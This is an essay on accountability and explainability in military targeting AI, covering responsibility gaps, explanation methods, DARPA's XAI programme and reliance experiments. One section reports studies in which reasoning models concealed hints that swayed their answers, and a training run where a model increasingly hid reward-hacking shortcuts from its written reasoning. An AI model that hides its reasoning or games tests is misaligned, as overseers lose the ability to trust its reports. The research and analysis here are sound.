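Mistakes seldom lead to criminal liability, whether or not a machine contributed. After an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, killing 42 people, the military disciplined 16 of its personnel but brought no criminal charges, on the ground that nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Nobody was disciplined for the Kabul drone strike of 2021. Some international judges have accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. That standard might cover an officer who approves hundreds of names knowing that many are probably wrong.

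The operator may also take too much of the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", because the person nearest to a machine absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. An analyst who has 17 seconds for each target is in this position. The people who set the pace, cut the staff and chose the software had more control over the result.

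Developers are the hardest to hold liable. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from claims over a design if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned of dangers it knew about. An AI model fits this test badly because its weights are set by training, not specified by anyone. But a court might dismiss a suit by victims' families before applying the test. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of the passengers sued the United States and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis system. An appeals court dismissed the claims in 1992, largely because American law bars suits over the combat activities of US forces.

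States are responsible for what their armed forces do, and can pay compensation without identifying a guilty person. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Flight 655's Iranian victims, without admitting liability. It also paid China $28 million for the embassy it bombed in Belgrade, and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. In both cases, it paid after pressure from another government. Families are much less likely to be compensated if their government is weak or at war with the attacker.

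### Does opacity leave nobody to blame?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because their makers can't fully predict or control them. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow argued that it would be unfair to blame programmers for behaviour they couldn't foresee, or commanders for choices they didn't control, and that punishing the machine would be meaningless. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that somebody can answer for each death.

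This argument can also apply to decision-support software, even though a person makes the final choice, because the software can be opaque. Suppose engineers have tested a detector thoroughly in towns, deserts and snow. One evening it labels an ambulance a rocket launcher, because of some combination of low sun and a ladder on the roof. The commander has kept within the tested limits, and the officer has checked the picture, which is blurred. The people in the ambulance are killed. Nobody can find out why the model gave that label, and the engineers, the commander and the officer can each truthfully say that they did their job.

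Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller answer that engineers have long dealt with failures of this kind. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), they compare weapons with bridges and medicines, for which somebody has to decide how much risk is tolerable. If the detector wrongly marks one vehicle in 1,000, a commander who uses it on 20,000 should expect about 20 mistakes without knowing which they will be. Whoever accepted that rate has to justify it, and is to blame if it was too high. If the rate was reasonable, the deaths were a terrible accident for which nobody deserves punishment.

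The reply is even stronger for an untested system. An officer who fires down a dark street can't escape blame by saying they couldn't see who was there, because the fault was firing without looking. In the same way, a commander who uses a detector without knowing how often it fails is responsible for taking that risk. If opacity were an excuse, commanders would also have a reason not to ask how their software works.

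I think the reply rebuts the claim that nobody is to blame, at least where testing was poor, and the scarcity of published error rates suggests that poor testing is common. It is less successful at identifying the right person. A minister buys the system, an official waives a test, a commander sets the daily number of targets and a captain approves the two-hundredth name of the shift. The captain may have no way of knowing that the official waived the test, and may be punished for refusing to work. Blame should mostly fall on those who could have demanded the test or slowed the pace.

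The comparison with bridges is also limited because attackers must verify every target as far as is feasible, while an engineer doesn't reinspect a bridge each time a car crosses it. A low average error rate therefore can't excuse an officer who failed to look at the ambulance again when there was time.

For some wrong attacks, someone may also be responsible but nobody can identify them, because the log is missing or the report is secret. Record-keeping, such as the target-selection records the Senate would require, could help with this practical problem.

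Another remedy is to make states pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons even when nobody was at fault, as the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016). Many countries already hold companies liable in this way for accidents with explosives. If the rule covered targeting software, victims' families would not have to show how a model worked, and armed forces would have a financial reason to test it. But states would first have to agree to the rule, and families would still have to prove whose missile caused the harm.

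## What can a system explain, and do explanations improve decisions?

Explainability is a system's ability to give users reasons they can understand and check for its outputs. Some explanations show which part of a picture raised a score, and others show where a piece of evidence came from. The Minab case suggests that an accurate explanation can still fail to reveal that a record is old, so it matters which kind an officer sees.

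### A depot that has closed

Suppose that in March 2019 a satellite photographed a long building on the edge of a town. It was an ammunition depot, with lorries at the loading bay and earth banks around the building to contain an explosion. The army moved out in 2021, and a charity now stores food there. In 2026, targeting software combines the 2019 photograph with an entry in a target database and shows an officer the label "ammunition depot", with a score of 90 out of 100. The detector correctly identified the building in the photograph as a depot, but the photograph is out of date.

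A heat map highlights the parts of a picture that raised the score most. One can be made by covering a small patch of the picture with a grey square, running the detector again and recording how far the score falls. If covering the lorries cuts the score from 90 to 55 and covering part of the roof cuts it only to 89, the map shows the lorries in red and the roof in blue. Here it would highlight the lorries and the earth banks. A good analyst would look at the same things, so the map would probably reassure the officer, but it would not show the date.

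Heat maps are better at revealing when a detector relies on the wrong features. For *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ten of the 27 students who saw its results trusted it at first, but only three did after seeing which parts of the pictures it had used.

Feature attribution divides a score among the pieces of evidence behind it. The best-known method uses Shapley values, which come from a formula for sharing a group's earnings fairly among its members. To compute them, the software calculates the score for each combination of evidence.

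| Evidence | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Photograph only | 50 |
| Database entry only | 40 |
| Both | 90 |

Adding the photograph first raises the score by 40 points, and adding it after the database entry raises it by 50, so its share is the average, 45. The database entry adds 30 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its share is 35. The two shares add up to the full rise from 10 to 90. With ten pieces of evidence there are more than 3.6 million possible orders, so software usually estimates the averages from a sample of them.

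The officer would see two pieces of evidence that both seem very important. If an analyst wrote the database entry after looking at the 2019 photograph, the two are really one piece of evidence, but the chart would not show this. It would also not show the photograph's age unless the date was one of the inputs. Even then, if the model did not use the date, the date's share would be zero, and a display that listed only the largest shares would leave it out.

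A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have altered the result, such as "the software would not flag this building if there were no lorries at the loading bay". The software tries many changes to the inputs and looks for the smallest that brings the score below the threshold. The officer could check this explanation by sending a drone to look for lorries, but it would find some because the charity uses them to deliver food. The new pictures might still help if an analyst noticed the charity's sign. If the date was an input, the software might instead produce "it would not flag this building if the photograph were more than eight years old", which would reveal the problem at once.

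Some models are simple enough for a person to read. One might give a building three points for earth banks, three for lorries at a loading bay and two for a guarded gate, and flag any building that scores six or more. The depot has all three features, so it scores eight. Anyone who reads the rules can see that none of them considers the photograph's age, and a tester could add one that does months before the attack. If that rule subtracted three points for a photograph more than two years old, the depot would score five and the software wouldn't flag it. But the model still needs a detector to find the earth banks in the picture, and the detector is usually too complex for anyone to read.

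People can see how a model works and still miss its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output, but worse at correcting it when it was badly wrong. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had overloaded these participants.

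A language model can write out its reasons: "The imagery shows lorries and earth banks typical of ammunition storage, and the target database confirms this." This describes the evidence accurately, but the present tense suggests that the lorries are there now. The officer could ask how old the photograph is. The model will probably give the date if it has it, but otherwise it may either state that the date is unavailable or make one up.

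Links to source, date and confidence would expose the problem directly. The officer might see that the photograph dates from March 2019, that the database entry relies on the same photograph, and that there is no later evidence. The links wouldn't explain how the detector works, though. If it had mistaken a barn for a depot because of snow in yesterday's photograph, the dates would look fine, and a heat map would be more useful.

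| Explanation | Would it reveal the old photograph? | A mistake it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | No | The detector is reacting to snow |
| Feature attribution | Only if the date is an input and appears on the chart | One weak report accounts for most of the score |
| Counterfactual | Only if the date is an input | The label depends on a single detail |
| Readable model | It would show that no rule concerns age | A missing or badly chosen rule |
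| Written reasoning | Only if the model has the date and includes it | Two reports contradict each other |
| Source, date and confidence | Yes | The software has counted one report twice |

### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran the largest military effort to develop explanations. It invited proposals in August 2016 and ran the program from 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe the aim as systems that users can understand and "appropriately" trust, so increasing trust was not enough. Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed questions a user should be able to answer, including "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?"

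Eleven teams built explainable systems, another studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory led the evaluation. The two main intended users were an analyst deciding which of the software's findings to follow up and an operator sending an autonomous vehicle on a mission. Some teams worked on readable models, others changed neural networks to produce explanations along with their answers, and others probed an opaque model from outside and built a simpler approximation of it.

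DARPA expected the most accurate models to be the hardest to explain, but its programme found some exceptions. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a July 2021 slide deck by the programme's manager, Turek, describes a technique called Guided Zoom, which compares the image regions behind a new decision with those the classifier learned from in training. On the task of telling similar aircraft apart, it raised accuracy from 87.5 to 88.9 percent, which removes about one error in nine. The technique improved the model itself, so the gain did not depend on anyone reading an explanation.

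Explanations may help testers more than the officers who approve strikes. Wood and Rebera point out that whether an explanation is useful depends on who needs it and for what task. One of DARPA's tools helped people check whether someone had planted a hidden fault in a classifier. According to Turek, a person using the tool did better than the automated detectors available in September 2020. A tester can spend days on such a search, but an officer with three minutes for each target doesn't have time for it.

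About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, about 10,800 of them unsupervised, for example through an online work platform. Turek reports that users preferred systems that gave explanations, but that the explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. The effort of interpreting explanations could also make performance worse.

The slides also report that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases. That effect would be very valuable in targeting, but the slides give no effect sizes, and several later experiments suggest the opposite. Another result shows why the choice of measure matters. Radiologists who saw example images chosen to explain an algorithm's decisions about collapsed lungs were better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition.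 An officer might likewise learn to predict when software will label a building a depot without getting better at recognising depots.

Some of the original plans proved too ambitious. The psychology team was supposed to build a computational model of how explanation works, but produced only a descriptive one. DARPA also dropped its plan to test every team on common problems, which makes the teams' results harder to compare.

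The teams put much of their code and research into a public toolkit, and the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E) featured the programme in *XAI* (2022). It is unclear whether any of the tools became part of Maven. In his slides, Turek had already turned to decisions that have no right answer, and proposed comparing a system's choices with those of trusted people in the same scenarios. DARPA took up this idea in 2022 in its In the Moment programme, which began with battlefield medical triage. A system could do well in such a comparison without being able to explain any of its choices.

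Most researchers who develop explanation methods don't test them on people. Suh and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory searched the literature on explainable AI and found tests with people in fewer than 1 percent of the papers.

### Accepting more advice or rejecting more errors

An explanation can make people accept more of a system's correct advice, reject more of its wrong advice, or both. Studies that report only trust or agreement can't distinguish these effects.

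In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 participants each answer eight difficult factual questions with help from a language model. The researchers varied whether the model's answer was right, whether it came with a supporting explanation and whether it came with links to sources.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
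|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations and links alone each made participants accept more right answers, but explanations also made them accept more wrong ones, while links alone made them accept fewer. The rates of agreement with wrong answers in the first row are high partly because the researchers chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot.

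The better format depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. If officers behaved like these participants, and software nominated 900 right targets and 100 wrong ones, they would approve about 704 right targets and 83 wrong ones with explanations alone, compared with about 661 and 68 with links alone. Explanations would therefore add 43 correct approvals and 15 wrong attacks. That tradeoff might be acceptable for a quiz, but probably not for attacks on buildings that might contain families.

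Some explanations did help people notice errors. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. Participants agreed with those answers 70 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent when the explanation was consistent. The depot explanation contains no such contradiction.

Links help only if people open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. When the model was wrong, people who opened a link found the right answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had links but didn't open one. More careful people may have been more likely to click. The participants' links were also real and mostly accurate, whereas a link to the old database entry would only have confirmed the officer's mistake. A date beside the label would be safer because the officer could see it without opening anything.

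Medicine is a closer comparison, because doctors also make serious decisions from images. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested 457 clinicians on written cases with chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. An ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heat maps showing which parts of the image influenced it. Deliberately biased models, including one that diagnosed pneumonia in everyone aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. When heat maps gave a visible sign of the problem by highlighting irrelevant parts of the image, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the 2.2-point difference was too small to rule out chance.

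In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed many experiments to compare human-AI teams with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. On average, the teams did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results vary). They did particularly badly in decision tasks, and neither explanations nor confidence scores reliably made up the difference. However, when the person was better than the AI, the team tended to do better than either alone.

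Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 74 studies and found a possible reason. Most of the experiments never told participants whether their decisions had been right, so participants had no way to learn when the AI's explanations were worth following. Teams given explanations but no feedback did 0.31 standard deviations worse than their better member alone. If results follow a bell curve, the average such team would rank about 38th from the bottom among 100 of the better members working alone. Teams given both explanations and feedback did 0.3 standard deviations better than their better member.

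The second estimate is much less certain. Its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, which includes zero benefit, and it is based on 24 results, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback. None of the experiments randomly assigned which participants got feedback, so another difference between the studies could explain the gap between the two estimates. The finding is still plausible, and it is discouraging for targeting, where officers often get no such feedback. An army could instead provide feedback in training, using recorded cases whose outcomes investigators have established.

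Showing people an AI's predicted probabilities may improve their decisions about as much as showing them its reasons. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several kinds of support in visual reasoning tasks and found that most of the gain in accuracy came from seeing the AI's answer. No added kind of support was significantly better than the others. People who saw predicted probabilities recovered from the most AI errors, but the difference could have been due to chance.

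The military evidence is more limited. In *Black Box Warfare*, more detailed information made Israeli personnel more willing to approve strikes recommended by software, but this doesn't show that such information helps people reject wrong targets. In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, West Point cadets received advice without reasons, so the results can't show whether explanations would have helped them. An army could test this by giving officers the same set of right and wrong targets with different kinds of explanation, then counting how often they approve wrong targets and reject right ones.

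### Plausible reasons that aren't the real ones

All of this assumes that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it shows what produced the output. The depot heat map could be faithful, since the detector did respond to the lorries, and the attack would still be wrong. An unfaithful explanation adds another problem, because the officer checks reasons that had little to do with the result.

Even heat maps can misrepresent what a model relied on. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers, which destroyed what it had learned. Some kinds of heat map hardly changed, because they mostly traced outlines in the picture. They would have drawn red edges around the depot whatever the detector had learned.

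Researchers often test the faithfulness of a language model's explanations by asking it a question, then asking again with a hint that suggests a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably caused the change, and a faithful account of its reasoning should mention it. For example, if a hint changes 200 answers and the model mentions it in 50 of them, the faithfulness rate is 25 percent.

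*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models that write out long working before they answer. When a hint in the question influenced their answers, the models disclosed it as little as 25 percent of the time for some kinds of hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which models wrote that they saw no hint, although it had demonstrably affected their answers.

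A targeting request can easily contain a hint about the expected answer. If a commander's note reads "assessed as a depot, please confirm", a language model may agree because of the note, then cite lorries and earth banks as its reasons. The officer would take this as a second opinion, although it largely repeats the commander's own.

A model's written reasoning may reveal more than its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports a keyword analysis in which 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts acknowledged hints, but only 28.6 percent of the answers did. An officer who sees only a short answer may therefore miss the most useful information. Saving the reasoning would help investigators, but it can run to many pages, and few officers would have time to read it for each target.

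Researchers also test a model's written reasoning by cutting it short, inserting a mistake or rewording it, then checking whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same after they remove half the reasoning, that half probably wasn't needed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often continue to write reasons long after their answer is fixed. It also cites studies finding that the reasoning tends to be faithful when a model can't do the task without it.

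This suggests that written reasoning deserves more trust for some military questions than for others. A model may need to work through distances, speeds and stops to calculate whether a convoy can reach a bridge before dawn, and an officer can check each step. But it may recognise a depot almost immediately and write the reasons afterwards. Faithfulness also varies between models. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which three reasoning models were much more faithful than ordinary ones, though the study tested only one kind of hint. Most of these results come from models that companies have since replaced, so an armed force would need to test the model it uses.

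Training can also make a model's written reasoning less honest. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to score well without properly doing the task, such as writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work. The penalty was meant to discourage shortcuts, but it could also train the model to stop mentioning them.

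Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

If those signs fairly measure the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training, there would have been about 126 by the end. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, and the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who relied on the written reasoning would have seen a modest decrease in shortcuts, although the total had grown by about a quarter.

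The run was small, and Google didn't use it in any released model. But in a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. A defence contractor could unintentionally create similar pressure. If officers rate a model's explanations during training and prefer clear, confident ones, the model may learn to leave out uncertainty.

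Armed forces can rely less on a model's own account. Ordinary software can record the date and source of each piece of evidence as it enters the system, and display them beside whatever the model writes. Because a separate program supplies the dates, training can't teach the model to leave them out. The record wouldn't show which evidence affected the answer, but for the depot it would be enough to know what evidence the model received.

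## Should explainability come first in defence systems?

Recording sources and dates is cheap, but getting a model to give reasons can cost time, money and perhaps accuracy, so armed forces have to decide how much weight to give explanations when they buy a system. The argument for putting explainability first runs roughly like this:

1. Commanders must be able to judge what they authorise.
2. To judge a recommendation, they need access to the reasons for it.
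3. Those reasons can expose errors that testing has missed.
4. Without a record of the reasons, nobody can assign responsibility for a mistake or learn from it.
5. Explainability should therefore rank above gains in speed or accuracy when armed forces buy and field systems.

Ranking explainability above performance could mean a strict ranking or a minimum standard. Under a strict ranking, an army would buy the more explainable of two systems even if the other performed far better. A minimum standard is much easier to defend. The army would reject any system that didn't explain its outputs to users well enough for the job, then buy the best performer among the rest.

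### Who holds this view

The fullest case for explainability is the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), by Scott Sullivan, a professor at West Point. Sullivan complains that states have retreated from explainability. NATO's revised AI strategy kept the principle but set no goals for it, and the US-led 2023 declaration on military AI doesn't mention it.

In *Algorithmic fog of war* (2021), Kwik and van Engers argue that using fully opaque AI in weapons could break the law of war. They want developers to build in some interpretability from the start, but to balance it against performance. According to the Asser Institute's *Performance or explainability* (2024), their later work offers decision-makers a legal guideline for striking that balance. This approach is closer to setting a minimum standard for explainability than to always ranking it above performance.

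Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, put understanding ahead of rapid deployment. Both work on data science for the Dutch defence ministry. They suggest that contractors could keep their systems closed to the general market but let trusted government partners audit them.

Governments mostly list explainability as one aim among several. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) lists it as one of five principles, along with accountability, reliability and security, attention to human impact, and reduction of bias and harm. A text from the 2026 international summit on military AI, published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists it alongside reliability, security and bias.

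The United States has put speed first. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a January strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants the newest models in service within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them.

### Do commanders need reasons?

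Few people dispute that commanders must judge what they authorise. The ICRC, the Red Cross organisation that promotes the law of war, considers human judgement crucial to complying with that law. Wood disputes that this judgement requires explainable systems. If soldiers can predict when a weapon will work, and hold it back when it won't, they may be able to use it responsibly without knowing why it behaves as it does.

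This argument is convincing for a missile that homes in on radar signals, but less so for a trained detector. Wood and Rebera point out that users may not know which mistakes the detector could make, and so can't set limits that prevent them.

A reliability figure also describes a group of cases, while the officer has to decide one. If a detector is right 95 times in 100, that figure doesn't show whether this label is one of the five wrong ones. Sullivan gives the example of a civilian who may be taking part in the fighting. An American naval handbook tells combatants to make an "honest determination" from all the relevant facts, which an officer with only a score doesn't have. But the officer could get them from the original video and reports, so the example supports access to evidence more than access to the model's workings.

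Sullivan also applies the argument to proportionality. Germany has stated that no abstract calculation of military advantage is possible. If software were used to weigh that advantage against civilian deaths, a commander might not be able to tell how it did so. That is a good reason not to use software for the weighing at all, because explaining the calculation wouldn't make it appropriate.

### The risk of false confidence

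Wood warns that explanations can make people trust a system too much. In an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, a classifier examined a picture of a dog. A heat map showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" looked very similar to one showing the evidence for "transverse flute". A user who saw only the husky map would probably have found it persuasive.

Wood also fears that armies will assume explanations let anyone with general AI training operate any system. Short explanations leave out the subtle factors behind a decision, and full ones take too long to read in combat. In later work, Wood adds that an explanation users recognise as wrong may damage trust more than no explanation would.

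The experiments on explanations partly support Wood, since a fluent written explanation can make people accept more wrong answers. Wood's objection is much weaker when the explanation is a date or a link to a source. A buyer could specify what each explanation must contain and require the contractor to show that reviewers reject more errors with the explanation than without it.

### What testing misses

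Supporters reply that testing can't cover an enemy who adapts. Suppose a detector has to work in five kinds of weather, six kinds of terrain and four seasons, against eight kinds of camouflage. That makes 960 combinations. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate in one combination is below about 1 percent, testers need 300 trials without a failure, or 288,000 trials for all 960. If the enemy then invents a ninth kind of camouflage, testers need another 36,000 trials to cover the 120 new combinations.

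Explanations have a similar weakness. Lindelauf and Meerveld acknowledge that the explainability of object detection often gets worse when conditions differ from the training data. An officer may therefore get the least useful explanations in the conditions that testers missed.

Designers, however, can use explanations before the enemy adapts. If heat maps show that a detector recognises artillery mostly by the barrel, designers can retrain it on photographs of guns with covered barrels. Wood criticises explanations for users but accepts this use. Mohan (2022) reports in *Managing Expectations* that finding faults before deployment was also one aim of the Swedish Defence Research Agency's work on explainable AI.

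Enemies that adapt can also be a reason to make a system less explainable. Kwik and van Engers note that designers may add randomness so that opponents can't learn to manipulate a system, but this also makes the system harder for its own users to predict. A readable rule is also easier to exploit if the enemy steals it.

### Learning from mistakes

Investigators need to know why a system failed so that they can correct it and decide who was at fault. Australian policy requires people to be able to trace how a system's inputs relate to its outputs. *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* (The Strategist, 2026) argues that this is unachievable for radio jammers that learn in the field and revise their models by the hour. The article, written by a maker of such jammers, proposes instead to judge officials on how carefully they tested and supervised the system.

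The author's company works on this technology, so it has a commercial interest in looser rules. But the author accepts traceability as the right standard for lethal targeting. The objection is also partly reasonable for a jammer, whose effects stop when someone switches it off. A jammer could still save its inputs and an hourly copy of its model. If each copy took a gigabyte, a month's copies would fit on an ordinary one-terabyte disk. Investigators could then rerun the decision that cut off an ambulance service's radios, even if they couldn't fully explain it.

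*Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, suggests that armed forces are more likely to settle for giving operators a general understanding of a system, but warns that this doesn't fully address accountability. Investigators who understood how jammers work in general, for example, still wouldn't know why a particular jammer had blocked a particular frequency.

The need to learn from mistakes is a strong reason to keep records and give investigators good tools, but it doesn't show that the officer needs an explanation at the time, or that armies should accept a less accurate system to get one.

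### The cost in accuracy and speed

An army that insists on explainable models may have to accept lower accuracy. Sullivan replies that opaque models "may (but also may not)" perform better, but offers no comparison. Rudin gives one in a 2019 paper. A rule based only on age, sex and previous offences predicted whether people in a Florida county would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial program that may use more than 130 pieces of information.

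A short table of personal details is much easier for a model to process than a blurred photograph, so readable models are more promising for ranking supply requests or sorting network alerts than for recognising vehicles.

A less accurate model can lead to fewer wrong attacks if its explanations help people catch enough of its errors. Suppose an opaque model is wrong in 5 of every 100 recommendations and an explainable one in 8. The catch rates below are invented.

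| Who reviews the recommendation? | Errors that get through, opaque model | Errors that get through, readable model |
|---|---|---|
| An officer with an hour, who catches 20% of the opaque model's errors and 60% of the readable one's | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| An officer with three minutes, who catches 20% and 30% | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Nobody | 5.0 | 8.0 |

If reviewers catch 20 percent of the opaque model's errors, the readable model is safer only if they catch more than half of the readable model's errors. No experiment has established these catch rates for targeting. A buyer would have to measure them and also count how many correct recommendations reviewers reject.

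A strict ranking would choose the readable model in all three rows, even when nobody could read it. That seems hard to justify.

The objection about speed is that a cautious force may lose. The Strategist article cites a 2025 exercise in Estonia in which about ten drone operators put two NATO battalions out of action in half a day. The battalions lacked good defences against drones. The exercise shows that fielding a technology late can lead to heavy losses, though it doesn't show that explainability requirements were to blame.

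Lindelauf and Meerveld answer that "fear clouds judgment", and that irresponsible deployment will be operationally unsound in the long run. This is plausible, particularly if an enemy learns to fool a system that its owners don't understand, but they give no figures. A state fighting for survival may also be defeated before the long-run problems appear. William Boothby, writing for the Lieber Institute, expects such a state to pursue any technology that promises a significant advantage.

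Given these objections, explainability shouldn't always come first, but states could still require a minimum standard that varies with how a system is used. Boothby suggests that states could set thresholds of trustworthiness for different uses, with perhaps ten out of ten for a decision to use nuclear weapons. This fits Wood and colleagues' argument that criticisms of one kind of military AI don't always apply to another.

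### Other ways to catch errors

Explanations compete with other safeguards for money and attention.

| Safeguard | What it is good at catching or preventing | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Reliance on the wrong feature or on one weak report | False inputs that the model used correctly |
| Realistic testing | Failures in known conditions, such as snow | Tricks the enemy has invented since |
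| Limits on area, time and target type | Attacks outside the plan, whatever their cause | Mistakes inside the limits |
| Independent data checks | Old records and misleading photographs | Errors that both sources share |
| Incident reporting | Faults that recur in several units | The first occurrence, and errors nobody notices |
| Training operators over time with one system | Odd behaviour that an experienced crew recognises | Rare faults and changes after an update |
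| Not using AI for a decision | Errors the software would have introduced | Human errors that software might have caught |

The main alternative to explainability is reliability measured in realistic tests. Boothby says tests must reproduce the data and tasks of the intended use, and that a new use needs fresh legal advice. That is hard to do while installing each new model within 30 days. In the Department of War memo, Hegseth lists "test and evaluation" among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers". This could mean removing obstacles to testing, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that testing itself is one of the blockers. An armed force that cuts testing can't rely on test results in place of explanations.

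Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* claims that the new approach measures success by adoption, not by reliability or performance. This is slightly overstated, because Hegseth also ordered measures of "mission impact". But a system could score well on both adoption and impact while making mistakes that nobody noticed.

Limits on area and time work even if nobody has predicted the fault, which is an advantage over testing. Data checks are best suited to errors like the one at Minab. Incident reporting and operator training depend on the organisation as well as the software. RUSI argues that solving problems of data and interpretability won't be enough to build trust, and that armed forces must also change their command structures and culture. For example, an analyst is more likely to report a near miss if the commander doesn't punish people for slowing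 down the work.

Some decisions may be too serious for any combination of these measures. UNODA's *Responsible by Design* reports that an international commission on military AI has recommended that states prohibit AI from autonomously selecting and engaging targets and keep it out of nuclear decision-making. States would lose little by following the nuclear rule, since leaders need time to deliberate anyway. Read literally, the rule on targets would also cover automatic missile defences, and removing the software from these could leave a ship's crew without effective protection.

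### A target recommendation with an hour to spare

Suppose software identifies a warehouse as a drone workshop and recommends striking it. It cites a photograph of vans, a cluster of phone calls and an informant, and the officer has an hour to decide. An explanation is most useful here. It lets the officer see within five minutes that the informant's report accounts for most of the target's score. An analyst then spends half an hour finding the original report and discovers that the informant named the street but not the building. The officer still has 25 minutes to ask for a drone flight over the street or postpone the strike.

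If the model can't show what raised its score, the officer can use the original evidence in place of an explanation. The officer would need the dates and sources, and preferably an analyst who judged the evidence before seeing the score. If the score depends on thousands of phone records that nobody can assess independently, the officer should refuse to approve the strike until there is other evidence. A good average accuracy rate wouldn't be enough to justify approval, because there is time to look further.

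### A drone without a link

Nobody can read a drone's explanations after it loses contact, and Wood says they have "zero value" during an unsupervised mission. An explanation prepared beforehand can't solve this problem, because a list of everything the drone might encounter would be either too long to use or incomplete.

Designers and testers could still use explanations before launch. If they found that the detector reacts to tarpaulins, a commander could keep the drone away from roads where farmers cover their loads with tarpaulins. Investigators could use a saved record afterwards, but only if someone recovered the drone's computer.

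During flight, tested accuracy and limits on area, time and target type have to replace explanations. The drone should also break off if its software detects a fault or an image very unlike its training data. Boothby wants testers to check that a system reliably warns its operator when it isn't working as designed, but a warning doesn't help if the operator can't receive it.

Nobody can review the drone's choice of target, so a more accurate detector is better, even if it is opaque. If the detector's expected errors are still unacceptable in the area, the commander shouldn't launch the drone.

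### A cyber response in seconds

Defence software that isolates a server within seconds also acts before anyone can read an explanation. But unlike a drone strike, the isolation can be reversed, so an operator who reads the explanation a minute later can still undo a mistake and prevent most of the harm.

In the earlier brigade headquarters example, the software wrongly isolated a server after a routine update and logged only "malicious activity contained". If it had immediately shown the engineer who installed the update that the server had begun contacting dozens of unfamiliar machines just afterwards, the engineer might have recognised the mistake in two or three minutes instead of 50, before the headquarters packed up to move.

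Until someone reads the explanation, the people responsible for the network have to rely on limits set in advance, such as a cap on isolations per hour. They could also make the software reconnect a server after ten minutes unless an analyst objects, but this would let a real intruder back in if the analyst was slow.

These arrangements don't work for an agent that deletes an enemy's data or disables a server in another country, because an explanation a minute later may come too late to prevent the harm. As with the warehouse, a person should review such an action beforehand, even if the delay gives the enemy time to move.
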